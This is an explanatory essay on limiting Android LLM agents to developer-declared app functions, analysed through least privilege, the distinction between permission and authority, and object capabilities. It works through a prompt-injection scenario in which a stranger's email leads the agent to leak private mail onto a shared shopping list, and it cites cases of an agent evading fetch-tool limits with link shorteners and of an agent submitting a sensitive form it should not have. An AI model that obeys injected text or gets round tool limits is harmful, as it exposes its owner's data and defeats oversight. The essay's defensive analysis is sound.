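# Limiting an LLM agent to app functions chosen by developers: object capabilities, least privilege and the problem of composition

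## How an agent turns a request into app function calls

A language model only produces text. To book a table or change a calendar entry, it needs other software to read part of that text as a command, carry the command out and return the result to the model. The model and that software together make up an agent. One way to limit an agent is to have the software accept only calls to app functions, which are functions that app developers have written and marked for agents to use. Android, Google's operating system for phones, offers this under the name AppFunctions. An agent's function list is all the app functions and other tools that it can call at a given moment.

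Two ideas from computer security, both decades older than today's language models, are relevant to choosing which functions an agent can call. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the rights its job requires. In the object-capability model, a program can act on an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. How far a function list meets either standard depends on how a call is made, especially which steps a program checks and which it leaves to the model.

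### From the developer's code to the phone's index

To offer a function in an app to agents, the developer puts an annotation (a label that the compiler can read) above it. For example, Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* shows `addItemsToShoppingList`, a function written in the programming language Kotlin, under the annotation `@AppFunction`. Google renamed the annotation `@AppFunctionDeclaration` in October 2026, according to the release notes in Google's *appfunctions*, so older and newer code samples use different names for it.

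The developer also writes a comment above the function, explaining in ordinary English what it does and what each argument means. Programmers normally write such comments for one another, but here the compiler copies the comment into the function's public description, which the model uses to judge whether the function fits a request. Weiss (2026), in *Build intelligent Android apps*, walks through a demonstration travel app named JetPacker and tells developers to treat these comments as part of the product, because clear descriptions of the arguments directly affect how accurately the agent calls the function.

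When the developer builds the app, a compiler plug-in generates a service, through which Android runs the functions, and an XML file that describes each function with its arguments and return type. The developer then registers the service in the app's configuration, as Google's *Add the AppFunctions API to your app* describes. The registration names a permission, `BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE`, which Google requires so that only the operating system can connect to the service. Other apps on the phone therefore have to go through Android to reach the functions.

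Android indexes these descriptions when the phone starts and whenever an app's package changes, according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*. The developer decides in advance which functions could appear in the registry, but the set that an agent can call can change while the app runs. An app can switch its own functions on and off, for example to hide a feature from users who have no access to it. From the Android release code-named Cinnamon Bun, an app can also register functions that exist only while a particular screen is open. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* gives the example of a function that returns the content of the note on display.

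### From the request to the call

Google's own example of a request that spans two apps is to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and put the ingredients on the shopping list. It involves these two functions:

`searchEmails(query: String): List<EmailSummary>`

`addItemsToShoppingList(items: List<String>): ShoppingList`

Each line lists the function's name and inputs before the last colon and its output after it. The first function takes a search phrase and returns summaries of matching emails, and the second takes any number of pieces of text and returns the list with those pieces added.

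The agent first searches the registry. It needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission to find and run functions in other apps, though an app can always run its own functions without it. The search returns descriptions of the functions, and another query shows which ones the apps have switched on. The model uses the owner's request and these descriptions to choose a function and a value for each argument. In this example, it chooses `searchEmails` with a query such as "Lisa noodle recipe". The agent's software puts this choice into a request object and passes it to Android, which wakes the mail app if necessary and runs the function inside that app. The agent then receives a result or an error.

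The model then reads the email summaries, picks out the ingredients and produces a second call that passes them to `addItemsToShoppingList`. A sequence like this, in which later calls depend on the results of earlier ones, is called a chain. The model assembles the chain while handling the request, so neither app's developer needs to have planned it or to know that the other app exists.

Even a request within one app can require a chain of function calls. When a JetPacker user asks the agent to add a five-dollar coffee to the expenses of a Paris trip, the agent must look up the trip's identifier before it can record the expense. It needs only the identifier, but the search function that Weiss shows returns whole six-field trip records, which also include the title, destination, dates and participants. Google reminds developers that agents may process requests on a server to use a larger model,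 so this data may leave the phone.

### What the software checks

The strictest check is on the function's name. If the model names a function that no app has declared, Android returns an error without any code from the app's developer. The model therefore cannot delete a mailbox by inventing a function called `deleteAllEmails`. Requests for a function that an app has switched off also fail.

Checks on the arguments are looser. In October 2025, the AppFunctions library began to enforce required fields and to check values against limits declared by the developer. A developer can restrict a whole number or a piece of text to certain values, and can require text to match a pattern, but a parameter declared only as text accepts any text. Google tells developers to test their functions with blank text, with numbers outside the sensible range and with "dollars" where the code expects "USD", because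 "inputs come from a model rather than constrained UI controls". A menu of currencies on a screen limits what a user can enter, but a function call bypasses the menu. It can also bypass defaults. If a Kotlin function returns ten results by default and the agent leaves the number out, the function receives zero.

Android also checks the caller, and allows only what Google describes as trusted, system-privileged apps to act as agents. In the first preview of the feature, this meant in practice the phone's default assistant, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024). The app that provides the function plays no part in the check. From the Cinnamon Bun release onward, Android gives it an empty string in place of the caller's name, and Google had already urged developers not to treat callers differently. In October 2026, Google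 added an annotation for restricting access to a function, which gives developers some control in advance, but once a call arrives, the shopping list app cannot tell which assistant made it. Even if it could, it would not know whether the model had understood the user correctly, because the same agent app makes the call either way.

### What the model decides

The model makes the remaining choices: which of the available functions to call, with which values, in what order, and when to stop. Developers can try to steer these choices through the comment on each function and through general instructions on how an app's functions go together. Google mentions that these instructions can include "constraints", but these are text and work only as far as the model follows them. If a developer declares a limit on a number, however, ordinary code checks the number regardless of how the model interprets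 the description.

Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* raises the concern that, under this division of labor, the agent may pick the wrong contact, set a reminder the owner never wanted or buy the wrong thing, because nobody checks each step by hand. All of these can be valid calls. A check of names and types finds no error because the contact exists and the reminder has a title and a time.

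### Availability, and other routes into an app

AppFunctions works on Android 16 and later, but few agents can yet use it in full. In February 2026, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described the first uses. Owners of Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones could ask Google's assistant Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini would call a function in Samsung's gallery app and show the photos. They could then have Gemini text the photos to friends, which makes this another chain. Gemini could also act in calendar, notes and task apps on devices from several manufacturers. As of May 2026, the connection to Gemini was still in a private preview with trusted testers.

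Access has since widened somewhat. On October 28, 2026, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced Google's Connected Apps Platform, also a preview, through which developers can bring their apps into Gemini and Google Search. *Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) reported that it was open only to developers based in the United States, who join a waitlist and gain access in phases. Developers who want to see how Gemini calls their app functions now have to join this preview, but anyone can test functions on their own phone with a test agent that Google provides. The AppFunctions library reached the release candidate stage on November 4, 2026, and Google has not yet published a stable version.

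Rao also gives Google's count of more than 50 connected apps across Gemini and Search, but this is not a count of apps with app functions. According to AndroidGuys' *Google Android Dev Summit Unveils New Tools for AI Agents* (2026), developers can build these integrations either on the phone or, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), on a server. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 as a common format for agents to find and call tools. Google presents AppFunctions as the on-device equivalent, with each app in the role of an MCP server, and expects agents to consider local functions and remote tools together, so both can appear on the same function list. With WebMCP, web pages offer functions to an agent and run them on the user's device. The nearest counterpart on the iPhone is Apple's App Intents, which lets developers declare actions in their apps that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run.

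Some agents can also operate an app without calling its functions. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* lists an upcoming interface named Computer Control, which will let an assistant preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer operate an app through its screen, without any code changes by the app's developer. Gemini already does something similar for certain apps. It opens the app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the owner can confirm. In *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, Siddiqui (2026) found 114 apps on Google's list for the current stable release of Android and 20 more in a test version, although some of them, including Microsoft Word and Outlook, did not yet work. An app's functions therefore limit an agent only if the agent has no other way to operate the app. For example, if a food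 delivery app declares no function for placing an order, an agent that can use the app's screen may still be able to fill the basket.

### A search, a shopping list and a second reader

Suppose an agent has no access to the screen and can call only two functions, `searchEmails` and `addItemsToShoppingList`. Suppose also that the phone's owner shares the shopping list with a housemate, who sees every new item on another phone. Google's example refers only to the user's active list and doesn't say it is shared, but sharing is a common feature of such apps.

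Security engineers describe this kind of set-up in terms of sources and sinks. A source is where data comes from, and a sink is a call through which data leaves or causes an effect. The owner's mailbox, exposed through `searchEmails`, is a source. `addItemsToShoppingList` is a sink because it changes something outside the agent. It also returns the whole updated list, including anything the housemate has typed into it, so the list is also a source.

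Neither function looks dangerous, and neither description mentions sending anything to anyone. Google advises developers to offer only safe, non-destructive actions, such as creating a task or searching for notes, which are similar to adding an item and searching for mail. Google also advises them to share only data that is not highly personal or that the user has explicitly agreed to share. The mail search fits this advice less well, though a mail app's developer could reasonably reply that the owner is asking to search the owner's own mail.

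The items are plain text, so the model may fill them with "rice noodles" or with a sentence from a doctor's email. The second could happen by mistake, if the search returns several emails and the model copies from the wrong one. It could also happen through prompt injection, which is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. The owner's request, the function descriptions and the emails all reach the model as text, and a stranger can send the owner an email that includes an order to the assistant. If the model follows it, the resulting call has a valid name, arguments of the right type and a trusted caller. Android runs the call, and the shopping list app sends the new item to the housemate's phone like any other.

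## What a fixed list of functions does and does not limit

The housemate in the shopping list example cannot search the owner's mail, but a sentence from that mail can end up on the housemate's phone. Computer security distinguishes a program's permission, which covers what it may invoke directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can bring about, directly or through the behavior of whatever it may invoke. A function list sets out an agent's permissions, but whether the agent can do harm depends on its authority, which no list on the phone records.

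### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) explains the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the file `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Unix computer's user accounts. Alice has permission to read the file and to send messages to Bob. Bob does not have permission to read the file. If Alice reads it and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can learn everything in it, and neither program has broken a rule. In the paper's terms, Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission to read it.

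Bob's authority depends on both how permissions are arranged and what Alice does. Alice must be able to reach both the file and Bob, but if she stopped sending copies, Bob could no longer follow changes to the file, even though no permission had changed. In the phone example, the agent corresponds to Alice, the mailbox to the file and the housemate to Bob.

"Permission" and "authority" are near synonyms in everyday English. In *Permity*, a post to a mailing list on capability systems, Nicol (2026) proposed a single new word to cover both. Alan Karp, another member of the list, defended the distinction with the example of a home page. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds the page, but the web server shows its contents to anyone who requests the page. Someone who looked only at permissions might therefore think the file a safe place for secrets.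 Karp added that a program's authority changes when the object it calls starts to behave differently, even though its permission stays the same. For example, if the developer of a shopping list app added sharing in an update, the agent would call the same function as before, but each new item would also reach a second person.

What counts as a permission depends on which code is treated as the basic system and which as programs running on it. If the basic system is Android's own code, the agent has permission to send a request to the shopping list app, and the app then adds the item. If the app functions are the basic operations, the agent has permission to add an item. Miller and Shapiro point out that authority is the same under either description. The second is more convenient for judging a function list because each function counts as one permission.

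Research on agents often uses "permission" and "authority" more loosely. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), for example, treats the set of tools visible to an agent as its "standing authority". Miller and Shapiro would call that set the agent's permission, and the agent's authority, in their sense, can be much larger.

### Two readings of least privilege

The principle of least privilege has the same ambiguity. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also expected fewer unintended interactions among privileged programs, and fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege.

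Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and the 1975 text supports both readings. Saltzer and Schroeder concentrate on direct access to information and set aside indirect access, such as asking a database for the average of numbers that the user may not read one by one. This favors least permission. Two other points favor least authority. Saltzer and Schroeder call the separation of direct from indirect access perhaps the chief defect of their approach, because they see no conceptual reason for it, and they worry about unintended interactions, which are indirect effects.

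Miller and Shapiro give the example of a solitaire game, which needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's input and perhaps save a game to a file the player picks. On the widely used operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of the player's authority, so it could have searched the player's email and sold what it found. An agent that can call only two app functions is much more tightly controlled, but the two readings of least privilege still lead to very different limits on it.

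To put the ingredients from Lisa's email on the shopping list, the agent needs `searchEmails` and `addItemsToShoppingList`, so under least permission it should have only those two functions. With them, it can still search the whole mailbox and put any text it finds on the list, where the housemate will read it. Least authority would let it read only one recipe and add only the names of ingredients. A design can therefore fully satisfy least permission while granting far more than least authority allows.

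The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes defining least privilege for agents at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the arguments contain, how much data comes back to the model, and how much a helper agent receives. A fixed list of functions determines only which tools the agent can see.

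### Two kinds of bound

Authority depends on behavior, so nobody can determine it from a list. But Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways to set an upper limit on it.

An arrangement-only bound uses only the permissions. The analyst draws an arrow wherever one program may invoke another or pass it data, then looks for a path from the file to Bob. If there is no path, the answer is a reliable "no", whatever the programs do; otherwise it is "maybe". Because this method in effect assumes that every program is hostile, it can leave many cases at "maybe".

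A partially behavioral bound also uses knowledge of how some of the programs on the path behave. Suppose three programs are called Alice, Bob and Carol. To let Bob use Carol for a limited time, Alice gives Bob a small forwarding program, which passes Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. An arrangement-only bound must include the possibility that the forwarder hands Bob direct access to Carol. Reading the forwarder's few lines of code is enough to rule this out. Looking only at permissions can also understate access. A list of every program with permission to use Carol would omit Bob, even though Bob's messages reach Carol through the forwarder.

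In the shopping list example, the path runs from the mailbox to the agent, the list and then the housemate. An arrangement-only bound therefore gives "maybe" for every email in the mailbox. If the agent lost `addItemsToShoppingList` and had no other way to send anything out, the answer would become "no", but the agent could no longer add the noodles.

Setting a tighter limit on what the agent can do, without removing the function, requires knowledge about some component that the data passes through. For example, the shopping list app could accept only items from a fixed catalog of groceries. The agent could then no longer add a sentence from a doctor's email, whatever the model output. Such knowledge about the model is much harder to get. Its makers can train it not to copy private text and measure how often it fails, but a low failure rate in tests does not establish that it will never copy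 the wrong email.

### The argument for a function list

A developer might review every function on a list, find each one harmless, and conclude that an agent limited to the list is harmless too. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Every effect of the agent passes through a call to a function on the list.
2. The agent cannot lengthen the list.
3. Each function does only what its description covers, whatever arguments it receives.
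4. A chain of calls does nothing worse than its calls would do one by one.

Premises 1 and 2 fix which calls the agent may make, and premise 3 fixes what each call does. Together, these premises limit the agent's permission, but they don't limit what it can achieve by using the result of one call in another. Limiting its authority therefore also requires premise 4.

### Does every effect pass through the list?

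Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object. Android comes close to this for app functions, since a call to an undeclared or disabled function fails however the model words it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes software checks on each tool call as "a genuine guarantee at the boundary" they govern. However, these checks do not cover anything an agent can do without making a tool call.

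Control of an app through its screen is one such route. McCullough presented it as a way for agents to act in apps that have no dedicated integration, so it is most useful where an app has declared no functions. As additional safeguards, Google has the owner confirm before checkout and lets them follow the task in a live view and take over at any point. These safeguards depend on the owner's attention and on Gemini identifying which steps are sensitive.

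An agent can also affect the world through its replies to its owner. A stranger's email could lead the model to tell the owner that the bank has a new phone number, and the owner might call it. The only listed function involved is the mail search that the owner asked for. A phone maker can almost limit the agent to the listed functions by removing screen control and every other route to the outside, but an assistant that cannot answer its owner would be of little use.

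### Can the list get longer?

The list of functions is fixed only in the narrow sense that the model cannot add one by inventing its name. On a phone, the list grows whenever the owner installs an app that declares functions. According to Google, Android by default gives the calling agent "always allow" access to a new app's functions at installation. Since platform version 37.2, a developer can declare that an app supports user control at the time of the call, and Android then no longer grants this access automatically. For all other apps, the agent keeps its access until the owner finds and changes the setting.

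If a phone's owner installs a payment app to split one restaurant bill, and the app declares a function for sending money, the agent may gain that function without the owner having considered it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised skepticism toward any design that saves time by storing the result of an earlier check. "Always allow" carries a further risk, because the stored decision may be one the owner never made.

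An agent may also be able to change the list through its own calls. Some functions are available only while a particular screen is open, so calling a listed function that opens the screen would add them. This effect is limited because Google requires developers to declare even these functions in the app's files, where a reviewer can find them beforehand. That limit would not apply to an agent with a function that installs apps or connects new servers.

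Remote tools can lengthen the list much faster. The operator of an MCP server can add a tool without the owner installing anything. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems grant authorization once per session and put every tool from the connected servers into the model's instructions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that one common type of access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store code, lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access. Of those tools, 16 can write. That one connection would triple the list for an agent that had 20 functions on the phone.

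The agent's software could keep the list fixed by setting it when a task begins and refusing additions until the task ends. The owner would then have to approve new functions between tasks, which is somewhat less convenient but otherwise a modest change.

### Does each function do only what its description covers?

A function can match its description and still allow far more than a reader of that description imagines. Google describes `searchEmails` as a search for emails that match a query or a sender's name. The function takes any text, so this description covers searches of the whole mailbox, including for "test results" or "password reset" as well as "Lisa noodle recipe".

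Another of Google's examples, `createPlaylistFromQuery`, creates a playlist from a request in ordinary English, such as "top jazz albums from 2026". The music app has to interpret the text, but a reviewer can be fairly confident that the result will be a playlist, so the damage from an odd query is small. The free text in this function selects songs, whereas in the mail app it selects which private messages the agent sees.

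A function's description reveals least about its effects when it names only a mechanism and the argument determines the effect. For example, a function that opens any web link can also send data out, because a web address can contain almost any text, including a sentence from an email, and whoever runs the server receives that text when the page opens. "Opens a link" is still a correct description of the function. The effect of a function that fills in and submits web forms depends on the site, so the same function might subscribe the owner to a newsletter or cancel an insurance policy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages.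 Anthropic says the impact was minimal.

A function that runs code removes the limit almost entirely. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's computer, to look in a program's dependencies for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. A few minutes later, Firefox opened and went to the faulty dialog box, and then Safari opened. Willison had not told the agent to use browser automation. The agent had written commands that opened a test page, waited four seconds and ran a short Python program to find the browser window on the screen.

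The agent was trying to do what Willison had asked, and the episode caused no harm. But it shows that a developer can tell little about an agent's power from the number of functions on its list. An agent with a single function that runs any command can do whatever a command can do under the user's account. An agent with fifty functions that each set one alarm or look up one train time can do far less. A developer can limit what a function can do by replacing free text with a choice from fixed values, or by splitting one broad function into three with definite effects. The agent can still pass the wrong values in a permitted call, but a reviewer can then at least work out what the worst value would do.

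Even a narrow function may have effects that its description leaves out. If the shopping list app sends each item to a housemate, Google's description of `addItemsToShoppingList` is true but incomplete. The reviewer has to know what the app does after the call, and check again after the app is updated.

### Is a chain no worse than its calls?

Suppose the first three premises hold. The agent has no access to the screen, the list stays fixed during the task, and the reviewer knows that the shopping list app shows each item to the housemate. The reviewer approves `searchEmails` because it shows the owner's mail to the owner's assistant, which is what the owner wants. The reviewer also approves `addItemsToShoppingList`, which shows the housemate some text. Without the mail search, that text can come only from the request, the list itself or whatever the model makes up.

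When the agent calls the two functions in order, text from the mail can reach the housemate. Each function does what the reviewer expected. The harm comes from the source of the second call's argument, which a review of single functions does not cover. The premise is therefore false even for this list of two functions. One can also prove formally that functions that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

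Calls made by different agents can also combine. One agent might read mail and save notes, while another reads those notes and updates the shopping list. Neither has both the source and the sink, but together they can do what the single agent did. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem in companies, where permissions granted separately to several agents may combine across departments. It proposes looking for dangerous combinations at the design stage. *Trust Is Not a Score* also argues that least privilege is insufficient when workflows combine permissions. It proposes keeping the permission checks and adding a veto over the whole task.

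Developers can review each function, but reviewing every chain of calls would take too long. If an agent has 20 functions and can call the same one more than once, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible chains of five calls. At one minute per chain, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 27 years. Installing an app with one new function adds about 884,000 chains. The roughly 40 tools behind the GitHub token give about 102 million five-call chains by themselves.

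These figures leave out the functions' arguments. Twenty functions give only 400 possible ordered pairs, so a reviewer would quickly reach "search the mail, then add to the shopping list". Whether that pair is harmful depends on which email the model searches for and which words it copies, and because the arguments are free text, the number of cases to check is practically unlimited.

Cutting the list from twenty functions to ten reduces the number of possible sequences of five calls from 3.2 million to 100,000. This is an advantage of least privilege, and it fits Saltzer and Schroeder's aim of reducing unintended interactions. But a shorter list would not prevent the leak in the shopping list example, because the leak needs only two functions and the owner's request requires both.

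A reviewer could avoid checking all 3.2 million orderings, most of which are pointless, by marking each function as a source of private data, a sink that can pass data to another person, or both. This takes only 20 decisions. The reviewer could then forbid every chain that leads from a source to a sink. On the example phone, this rule would stop the agent from copying the doctor's email to the shared list. But it would also stop the agent from adding Lisa's noodles, because both requests use the same two functions in the same order.

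## Object capabilities, and whether an app function list is a set of them

To let the agent add Lisa's noodles but not a sentence from the doctor's email, a rule would have to apply to individual emails instead of whole functions. The object-capability model controls access at that level by giving a program rights to objects one at a time. Each right is a capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and lets its holder use it.

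### A list of pointers

By the mid-1960s several people could run programs on one computer at the same time, so one person's faulty program could damage another's data. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn proposed giving each computation its own list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it. A computation might be allowed only to read a segment, to read and write it, or to run its contents as a program.

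A program refers to an entry by its position. If it requests a word in segment 3, the supervisor (roughly, the core of the operating system) looks up entry 3 in that program's own list. The program can write any number, but if its list has five entries, a request for segment 9 fails.

A program can also start another program with fewer rights. Dennis and Van Horn had debugging in mind, where one program runs another that probably contains mistakes. The first program creates a separate list for the second and copies entries into it with an instruction called `grant`, which can make a read-and-write entry read-only but cannot pass on a right that the first program lacks. Another instruction, `ungrant`, removes an entry.

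The 1966 design has a forerunner of the app function. If many programs need to update the same data, its owner can give them a capability to start the owner's code at approved points, and the code then runs with the owner's C-list. Android similarly runs an app function inside the app, with the app's access to its own data. But a caller in the 1966 design also passes one of its own capabilities, which gives the owner's code the right to a particular object, while the caller of an app function normally passes text and numbers.

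### Objects, references and messages

Miller and Shapiro restate the model in terms of object-oriented programming. An object combines code with state, which can include references to other objects. A reference identifies an object, grants permission to use it and provides the means of using it, and no program can separate these three roles. Objects affect one another only by sending messages along references, and a message can carry other references.

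Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are objects, and Alice holds references to the other two. Alice can send Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol, and Bob can then use Carol too. Alice needs both references to do this. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) lists only three ways an object can obtain a capability. It can create the thing the capability refers to, receive the capability from a holder, or have it from the start because the object's creator put it there.

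All access therefore comes from earlier access, or in Miller and Shapiro's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If there is no path between two groups of objects, nothing their members do can create one. This depends on references being unforgeable. C++ doesn't meet this condition because a program can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and reach memory that nobody gave it. Some recent systems apply the model to code that agents write. In *LACUNA* (2026), for example, generated code can use only what the surrounding program makes available.

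### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that a user might type into a Unix shell, the program that reads commands and starts other programs:

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

Both commands copy the contents of the first file into the second. With `cp`, the shell passes two file names as text, and `cp` asks the operating system to open those files. The user might have typed any names, so the least authority `cp` needs to do its job includes all of the user's authority over files.

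With `cat`, the shell opens the first file for reading and the second for writing before `cat` starts. `cat` receives two file descriptors, which are small numbers that the operating system looks up in a table for that process, much like positions in a C-list. On an ordinary Unix system `cat` also runs with all the user's rights, but it doesn't need them. If the system took away everything except the two descriptors, the copy would still succeed, and a malicious version of `cat` could at worst write the wrong text into `bar.txt`.

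Habitat Chronicles applies the same idea to opening a document in Microsoft Word. Normally the user picks a file in a dialog box, and Word receives the file's name and opens the file using the user's general rights. The operating system could instead open the chosen file itself and give Word only a handle to it. The user would see the same dialog box and no extra permission prompt, because the click already shows which file Word should have.

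`searchEmails` resembles `cp` because the agent sends words and the mail app uses its access to the whole mailbox to find the emails they refer to. A function more like `cat` would start with Lisa's email already open and return its text.

### Weaker versions, withdrawal and isolation

Handing on a weaker version of a capability is called attenuation. The holder creates a small object that keeps the original reference and forwards only some messages. For read-only access to a file, the object forwards read requests and ignores write requests. These objects can be stacked without anyone changing a central settings table. A program with access to a whole file system can give another program access to one folder, and that program can give a third read-only access to one file in it.

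A capability system can revoke access, even though nobody can remove a reference from an object that holds it. Some researchers concluded that it could not, but Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that Redell had published a solution in 1974. Alice gives Bob a forwarder instead of the reference to Carol. The forwarder is a small object that passes messages on to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob then still has the forwarder, but it no longer passes messages on, and any program he has given it to loses access at the same moment.

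Confinement means preventing a program from passing on what it receives. Since messages travel only along references, an analyst can draw the references as a graph and check whether any path leads out. Miller and Shapiro describe a customer, Cassie, who wants to enter financial data into a calculator program without its maker, Max, receiving the data. Max supplies only the code. Cassie creates the running calculator and supplies every reference it starts with, so if none of them leads outside, the data stays inside, whatever Max wrote. She could not be sure of this if the calculator ran on Max's server, because she could not see its other connections. The argument covers only messages. A program might still signal to the outside indirectly, for instance by using the processor in a pattern that another program can detect.

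### Four models of access

*Capability Myths Demolished* compares four models of access control. Two of them start from a table that shows what each program or user (the rows) may do with each resource (the columns). An access control list stores one column, such as everyone who may read a file. The model of capabilities as rows stores one row, such as every file a program may read. In the model of capabilities as keys, a program has to choose which key to use for each resource, and can give copies of its keys to anyone. In the object-capability model, a reference both identifies a resource and gives access to it, and a program can pass the reference only to objects it already has references to.

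Android's access settings form a table of the first kind, with agents as rows and apps as columns. Google's Android Developers page *AppInteractionManager* describes one settings screen for the apps an agent may reach and another for the agents that may reach an app. The screens correspond to a row and a column of this table, respectively, and each cell covers an entire app.

In the first two models, the system identifies the caller and looks up whether to allow its request, and the caller doesn't choose which right to use. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority and treat it as a cause of the confused deputy problem, in which someone leads a program to use its rights for the wrong purpose.

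### Is an identifier a reference?

To call an app function, the agent's software supplies the name of the app's package, the identifier of the function and a set of named values, as Android Developers' *ExecuteAppFunctionRequest.Builder* specifies. The package name and identifier are text. Newer versions of Android also accept the two combined in one object, which is still a name that identifies the same function for every app on the phone. Any app can write down the name `searchEmails`, but Android rejects the call if the app has no permission to make it, so the right to call the function is hard to forge. In an object-capability system, an app could not name the function in a request without also having the right to call it.

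The agent's software can make function names work more like capabilities by drawing up a list for each task and refusing any name that isn't on it. Each name then works like a position in a C-list. If the model writes the name of a function outside the list, the call fails, just as a program's request for segment 9 fails when its C-list has five entries. In this limited sense, a function list can be a set of capabilities to call functions.

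The objects inside an app have no such protection. When the agent records a coffee in the travel app JetPacker, it specifies the Paris trip with an identifier it has looked up. If the model supplies the identifier of a trip to Tokyo instead, the call is still valid and the coffee is recorded under the wrong trip. Long random identifiers would be harder to guess, but this helps little if a search has already given the model the identifiers of both trips.

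*SchemaCaps* (2026) offers a test for finding such arguments. An argument is "authority-bearing" if its value can change the target of an action, send data to a destination, change whose account the action uses, or change how the tool runs. A trip identifier meets this definition. Filters and free content do not, so the test would normally not flag the search phrase in `searchEmails` or the items in `addItemsToShoppingList`. Yet the phrase determines which private messages the model reads, and the items determine what the housemate sees. Whoever classifies the arguments could still mark these two as authority-bearing, but would then need a policy on which search phrases and items are acceptable.

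Some Android functions refer to one object without any text from the model. Google's example `getActiveNoteContent` returns the note that is open on the screen. Each open screen can register its own version, and the agent's software uses the screen's identifier to pick one. The agent cannot use this function to read a note that is not open. However, the agent can look up these identifiers, so its right to read the note does not come from having one.

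### Does one permission open every function?

The `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission covers functions in other apps generally, and the owner's settings then allow or block access to each app. An owner cannot use these settings to let an agent search mail but not send it. The app's developer can switch off a sending function, but this also switches it off for an agent the owner would trust to send mail.

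Permissions for remote tools are often no finer, since one authorization gives access to every tool on an MCP server. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a tool call also has no verifiable link to the consent that justified it. With object capabilities, the request would include a reference that someone must have given the agent, and this would provide part of that link.

Miller and colleagues discuss POSIX capabilities, an older system with a similar weakness. Despite the name, these are a fixed set of flags that give Unix programs special powers. One flag lets a program change the owner of any file on the computer. No flag can stand for a single file, because files are created and deleted while the set of flags stays the same. Permission to call `searchEmails` is broad in the same way, since it covers every email in the mailbox, including any that arrive later.

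### Can the agent hand on a weaker version?

Suppose the main agent starts a helper agent to read Lisa's email and pick out the ingredients. Under the object-capability model, the helper would receive a read-only reference to that email. On Android, the rights belong to the agent's app, so a helper inside the same app has all the main agent's rights. Android has no general operation that turns the right to search the mailbox into a right to read one email.

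The agent's software can add restrictions. The policy language of *AgentCap* (2026) lets a grant carry a time limit, a budget and fixed parameters, and can limit how many levels deep agents may delegate. SchemaCaps lets each agent in a chain of delegation narrow the policy further. Both work only if every call goes through the software that applies the policy. A helper that could call Android directly would have the full rights of the agent's app.

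Android comes closest to attenuation with a feature for sharing single items. When an app function returns the address of an item, such as a photo, it can attach a right to read or write that item. Android Developers' *AppFunctionUriGrant* explains that such a right typically lasts until the phone restarts. A gallery app can therefore let the agent read one photo without giving it access to the whole collection, although the app can also extend the right to every address that begins the same way.

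This right is narrow, but it belongs to the agent's app, not to a single task. Android Developers' *AppFunctionUriGrant*, part of the developer library's documentation, describes attaching the right as equivalent to granting permission to the agent that runs the function. If the agent receives a photo in the morning, a separate task that has the photo's address can normally still open it in the afternoon. The address is again only a name, and Android checks separately whether the agent's app may use it.

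### Can access end in mid-task?

Switching off a function or blocking an app in the settings withdraws access for all of the agent's tasks at once. An agent can also make its calls as part of a session, such as a conversation in which the owner asks for a task (Android Developers, *AppInteractionSession*). This has been possible since version 37.2, which Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026) compares with an earlier release in August 2026. The session can track the owner's consent while the session lasts. The agent can close it, and Android closes it automatically when it reaches a maximum age.

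A session improves on "always allow" because consent can end with the task, but it does not make the consent narrower. In Google's example, the agent names whole apps when it creates a session, so a session for the noodle request would name the mail app, not Lisa's email. A forwarder, by contrast, could cut off one task's access to one email while another task continued to use the mailbox. Android's interface also still includes the call that uses no session.

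A model can also still have a tool's name after it has lost access to the tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined four programs that connect models to MCP servers. After a server had been removed, the model could still find the server's tools in the saved conversation and ask for one of them. The program then tried the call without checking whether the tool still existed, and the call failed. That was the safe result, but it happened because the tool was gone, and the program never checked whether the model still had a right to use it.

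### Where an app function list fits

Miller and colleagues use seven properties to tell the models apart. Object capabilities have all seven.

| Property of object capabilities | Android app functions |
|---|---|
| Naming an object always carries the right to use it | No. Apps, functions and items all have names that carry no rights |
| A program can create new programs with separate rights | No. Tasks and helpers inside one agent app share its access |
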